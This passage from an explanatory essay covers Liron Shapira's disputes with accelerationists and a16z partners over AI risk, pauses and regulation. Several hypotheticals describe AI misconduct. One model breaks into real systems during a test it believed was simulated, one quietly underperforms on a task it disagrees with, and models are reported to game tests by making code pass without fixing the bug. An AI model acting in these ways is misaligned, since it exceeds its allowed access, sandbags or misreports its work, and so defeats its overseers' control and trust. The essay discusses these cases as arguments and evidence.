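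In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), also from that March, the musician Grimes tells Verdon and Bayeslord that they are "freaking people out" by saying it's futile to try to stop the train, and that they might bring about the regulation they want to prevent. Bayeslord replies that he hasn't seen politicians talk about accelerationism at all.

Verdon's main objection to a pause is that someone would have to enforce it, which would mean the central control he dreads. Vitalik Buterin shares some of that fear but reaches a different conclusion. He debated Verdon in 2026 on a podcast from a16z's cryptocurrency arm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents his alternative, d/acc (the "d" stands for "defensive" or "decentralized"), as accelerating more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. They also discussed open-source software and hardware, and whether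 anyone can steer acceleration. Like Buterin, a person can distrust central power and still want to slow down or redirect some kinds of AI, particularly if one company would otherwise get far ahead of everyone else.

A pause might also need less power than Verdon fears. Tadepalli concludes that his estimate favors restricting research compute, which would mean monitoring large data centers rather than everyone's laptop. Kaplan describes a voluntary version from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in which each lab would commit to staying within a shared capability limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". None of this requires a world government, but a voluntary limit lasts only as long as every leading lab keeps to it, and a compulsory one would give somebody the power that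 worries Verdon.

### Has Verdon refused a rematch?

Shapira calls the 2023 Space "the only time Beff Jezos has ever not been too chicken to debate me". This is one side's taunt, and it doesn't establish what invitations Verdon received or why he might have declined them. Verdon hasn't avoided critics in general. Besides Buterin, he has debated Connor Leahy, who is at least as alarmed about AI as Shapira is, and in March 2023 he and Bayeslord argued about AI safety with the podcaster Nathan Labenz in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, an otherwise critical essay, credits Verdon with "some excellent questions", many of which lack good answers. It criticizes him for sliding between a bold persona and a moderate one, and argues that he should fully own or disown each position.

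## How does Shapira answer Marc Andreessen and his partners?

Marc Andreessen made his case for AI in two essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, he described AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He argued that the fear that it will kill everyone is a moral panic, like earlier scares about electric lighting and radio, and that people who stand to gain from the panic are exploiting it. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he wrote that slowing AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented if nobody had stopped it "a form of murder". He also listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

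Andreessen accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI. He would deal with them through existing laws and defensive uses of AI, and he considers a Chinese victory in the AI race the greatest risk. He thinks a ban would need a world government that monitors every computer.

### Does a machine have to want anything?

Andreessen calls the idea of killer AI a "category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, but AI is math and code and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He concludes that AI has no goals and can't want to kill anyone.

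But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still beats people. Shapira told Lumpenspace that he can't predict such a program's next move, but can "model it as an agent that's going to win at chess". In this sense, a system has a goal if it reliably steers toward some result and works around obstacles. So AI could be unsafe, contrary to what Andreessen says, even if he is right that it isn't alive.

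Lumpenspace replied that a mouse could equally model a human as an agent that will win at taking cheese. That's a good objection to guessing what a superintelligence will aim for, but it doesn't help Andreessen, because a mouse that misunderstands people can still get hurt when it is in their way. Andreessen also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he's right, it matters a great deal whether AI does what people intend, even if it isn't alive.

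Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills on a network it believes is simulated, but someone has mistakenly connected the test to the internet. The model ignores signs that the systems it finds are real and breaks into them to finish its task. Andreessen could fairly point out that people set the goal and made the configuration error. But the model wouldn't be under its makers' control in the sense that matters here, because it would be pursuing a goal where nobody wanted it to.

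A model might also quietly do poor work on a task that conflicts with values it picked up in training. That would be hard to reconcile with the comparison of AI to a toaster. It wouldn't fit Shapira's usual picture very well either, since he worries about an AI that is indifferent to what people value, and this one would have something like scruples. Neither imagined model is trying to seize power, so such behavior would be much better evidence against the claim that "AI has no goals" than for the prediction that AI will cause human extinction.

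Cases like these also suggest an answer to Andreessen's question, in his first essay, about what testable hypothesis the doomers have. One such hypothesis is that capable models will sometimes pursue a target in ways their makers don't want. Researchers can test that, and they have often caught models exploiting loopholes in their tasks, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but the same is true of Andreessen's confident view that it wouldn't.

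### Who gains from the fear?

Andreessen borrows a story that economists tell about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers wanted the ban because it let them sell alcohol at a profit. He compares sincere believers in AI doom to the Baptists, and people who would gain from regulation or who "are paid to be doomers" to the bootleggers. As a precedent, he cites the banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis, which he says the big banks captured and used to grow bigger than before.

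This is a good reason to read an AI bill closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Andreessen himself says the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. The same suspicion would apply to a16z, which makes money when AI companies grow, and in a small way to Shapira, who asks for donations to his show.

Andreessen also accuses doomers of calling for airstrikes on data centers. Shapira thinks people mischaracterize what Yudkowsky said. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban that governments would enforce much as they might enforce an arms treaty, using force if necessary. One can oppose that as dangerous without treating it as a call for private violence.

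### Is AI only statistics?

Martin Casado gave a more technical reason for calm in mid-2024, when the podcaster Nathan Labenz interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. Shapira played the interview and responded to it in Doom Debates' *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims* (2024).

Casado sees 80 years of steady progress in AI. Each time a machine masters something new, people announce that general intelligence is near, then find that the machine has mastered only that one thing. He thinks language models find the structure in a body of text and produce something like an average of it. Humans spent thousands of years sorting a messy world into concepts such as "tree" and "rock", and in his view the models can recover those concepts but can't create them.

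Casado also thinks people underestimate how many problems are rare. Suppose an IT help desk's chatbot answers 90 of every 100 requests. If 85 of those requests are password resets, the bot is solving only 5 of the other 15. He calls this a heavy-tailed distribution because a large share of the distinct problems rarely come up. His main example is self-driving cars, which he said still cost about three times as much to run as Uber after two decades and nearly $100 billion of investment.

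Casado once worked on physics simulations for the US nuclear weapons program, and he doubts that any computer could simulate the world well enough to master it. Labenz replied that people don't simulate the world either, but look at their surroundings and choose a sensible next step. He said an AI that did this better than people would already be a serious matter. Casado answered that acting in the physical world requires simulating it, and that he saw no sign of language models handling anything really new.

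Shapira's alternative is close to Labenz's. In Doom Debates' *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities* (2026), the re-release of his response, he defines intelligence as "hitting tiny high-value targets in exponentially-large search spaces". For example, if a program is 100 characters long and each position can hold any of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 possible strings, and hardly any of them do anything useful. A system that reliably writes one that works has hit a tiny target, whether it did so by averaging, by searching or by something we would call thought. The ability can also be measured, at least in principle, by how many times the options would have to be halved to leave one that works. If one option in a million works, that number is about 20.

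This definition is a better way to think about danger than asking whether AI is "just statistics", since how a machine works makes no difference to someone who loses to it. But it doesn't show which targets a particular system can hit. Casado agrees that computers excel at chess and arithmetic, where fixed rules limit the search. The definition can't settle whether that success will carry over to messy, unfamiliar problems, which is where he and Shapira disagree.

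### Did Shapira's claims age well?

When Shapira re-released the episode in May 2026, he wrote that his claims from 2024 had "been aging well". He is mostly right about capabilities. Casado had told Labenz that an attack program able to do the thinking of a human hacking team was "at this point science fiction", and that a demonstration might warrant a discussion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign, which comes close to such a demonstration.

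Casado's descriptions of AI have also changed. In 2024 he saw no step change in the nature of software. In later interviews transcribed by StationLM, he calls generative AI "a totally new behavior" and says software engineers are "probably getting legitimately disrupted as a discipline".

Casado's record on mathematics is harder to judge. In a 2026 livestream, Shapira covered OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Casado had always expected machines to do well where axioms constrain the search. But he had also said that language models do what the average person would do, and the average person doesn't settle conjectures that experts couldn't.

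Some of Casado's forecasts have held up. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some kinds of research task than at others, as he would expect. He also offered to bet a dollar that no company would have 80% of the AI model market within two years. He would have won, because Anthropic's $44 billion annual run rate, discussed on Shapira's livestream, is similar to OpenAI's revenue. His prediction for 2027 was that agents would get "80% there" at jobs like booking a trip.

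Casado expected that nobody would die in an AI takeover, and nobody has. But Shapira puts most of the risk of extinction in the years still to come, so the past two years are very little evidence of which of them is right. Faster progress does make Shapira's dates more plausible, and models' tendency to exploit loopholes gives some support to his doubts about alignment, but neither is enough to justify a 50% chance of extinction.

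### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

Casado's views on policy follow from his forecast. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) told a Senate forum that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data", and warned that they could push lawmakers into harmful rules. He wants governments to regulate what people do with AI, as they did with the internet even after worms had shut down important systems. But when Labenz said that a company selling an AI that makes phone calls should ensure that it refuses flagrantly criminal requests, Casado called that "totally fair".

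California's SB 1047 took the approach Casado opposes. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Shapira discussed Casado's opposition to the bill in *Doom Tiffs #1* on 25 September 2024, four days before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Casado had told Labenz that there is "no correlation between danger and compute". That is too strong, because more compute generally makes a model more capable, but he had a point about the threshold. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit catches fewer of the models it was meant to cover. A law based on tests of what models can do, rather than on operation counts, could avoid this problem. Casado's alternative would not cover a model that broke into outside systems during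 its developer's own tests, because there would be no criminal user to punish.

Shapira returned to both Andreessen and Casado in *AI Twitter Beefs #3* in January 2025. Casado was already stepping back from the debate over AI regulation, as Brice (2024) had reported the previous December in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*.

### What does Horowitz's view of nuclear weapons show?

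In Doom Debates' *Ben Horowitz says nuclear proliferation is GOOD* (2024), Shapira says he is "shocked" that Horowitz, who co-founded a16z with Andreessen, approves of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. Shapira asks why anyone should take the firm seriously on AI regulation if it can't appreciate the risk of nuclear proliferation.

Shapira has good reason to worry about proliferation. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs that could fight each other. Twenty such countries would make 190 pairs, with more warheads to lose and more chances for a false alarm. Many of those pairs are friendly, and deterrence may well have prevented some wars, but it has to keep working every time. Shapira fears many rival owners of superintelligence for much the same reasons.

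Horowitz could still be right about AI even if he is wrong about bombs. Shapira is judging the firm's credibility here, as Andreessen judges that of safety researchers when he calls them bootleggers. a16z's case for open AI also doesn't depend on the comparison. Andreessen argues that AI differs from plutonium because math and code are so easy to obtain. The chips that train leading models are not easy to obtain, however. Casado told Labenz that he would support action against any single mechanism with "massive destructive power", such as nuclear weapons, but he sees no evidence that AI is one.

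### What would a year's delay cost?

Andreessen's claim about lives deserves a more careful answer than his claim about toasters. Chase Mann's argument for hurrying toward AGI depends on the same idea, that people die while they wait. About 60 million people die each year, out of 8 billion. Suppose that AGI would cure every cause of death, and that pausing for a year would postpone the cure by exactly a year. The pause breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by:

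60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If the pause leads to 60 million deaths, it is worth it if it cuts the risk by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average, but not if it cuts the risk by half a point, which saves 40 million.

Someone with Shapira's 50% P(doom) should support a one-year pause if it would remove more than about one sixty-seventh of the danger. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% should reject the pause even if it would make AI safe, because that would save only 800,000 lives on average. Accelerationists can also accept a high P(doom) and deny that waiting helps. Andreessen thinks a pause would hand the lead to China, which he considers worse. And if safety researchers learned nothing during the year, people would face the same risk 12 months later, after 60 million more deaths.

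Shapira's side can dispute the assumption that preventing all those deaths depends on the next generation of AI. If a pause would delay preventing only a tenth of them, the break-even figure falls to 0.075 points. Labenz told Casado that he had asked Google researchers building an AI doctor whether they could manage if Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a current model, were the best they ever got. They thought they probably could, though it would take longer. A ban on training more powerful models would therefore still allow some of the medical benefits.

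The calculation also counts people whom AI would have killed anyway as deaths caused by the pause. At a 50% P(doom), correcting for this lowers the break-even point to about 0.38 percentage points. The calculation also includes only people who are alive now, while Andreessen hopes for a population of 50 billion or more. If extinction means losing those 50 billion, the break-even point is 0.12 points. Mann could reasonably reply that he cares more about people who already exist. A longer pause would have to cut the risk by more, about 7.5 points for ten years on the original assumptions.

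The programmer Casey Muratori asked Shapira whether he would drive to work if there were a 0.1% chance of a crash that destroyed all of humanity. Shapira said he wouldn't. Almost everyone would agree, since a commute isn't worth an expected 8 million deaths (0.1% of 8 billion). But by the first calculation above, a 0.1% risk would be worth taking to end death a year sooner. Anyone who still refuses must give extinction some extra weight, most plausibly because of the future generations it would prevent.

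If people who delay a cure are responsible for the deaths that follow, as Andreessen implies when he calls such delay murder, then people who release a dangerous system are responsible for the deaths they risk. A 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths.

### Has anyone at a16z replied?

Andreessen, Horowitz and Casado do not appear to have answered Shapira directly. Their firm, a16z, hasn't abandoned its position, and on 1 January 2026 it re-aired the conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. On The a16z Show, Horowitz has predicted that AI will end traffic deaths, cure cancer and end poverty "as we know it". Casado mostly changes the subject in reply to people like Shapira because, according to a16z, he believes that debates about AGI often obscure more meaningful questions about how technology creates value.

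Andreessen now argues that utopians and doomers alike expect change too fast. This is in some tension with his manifesto, in which he wrote that we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff". If he is right now, Shapira's estimate of a 40% chance of losing control of AI by the early 2030s is probably too high. But if change is slower, a year's delay for caution's sake would also postpone fewer cures, and Andreessen would have less reason to call it murder.
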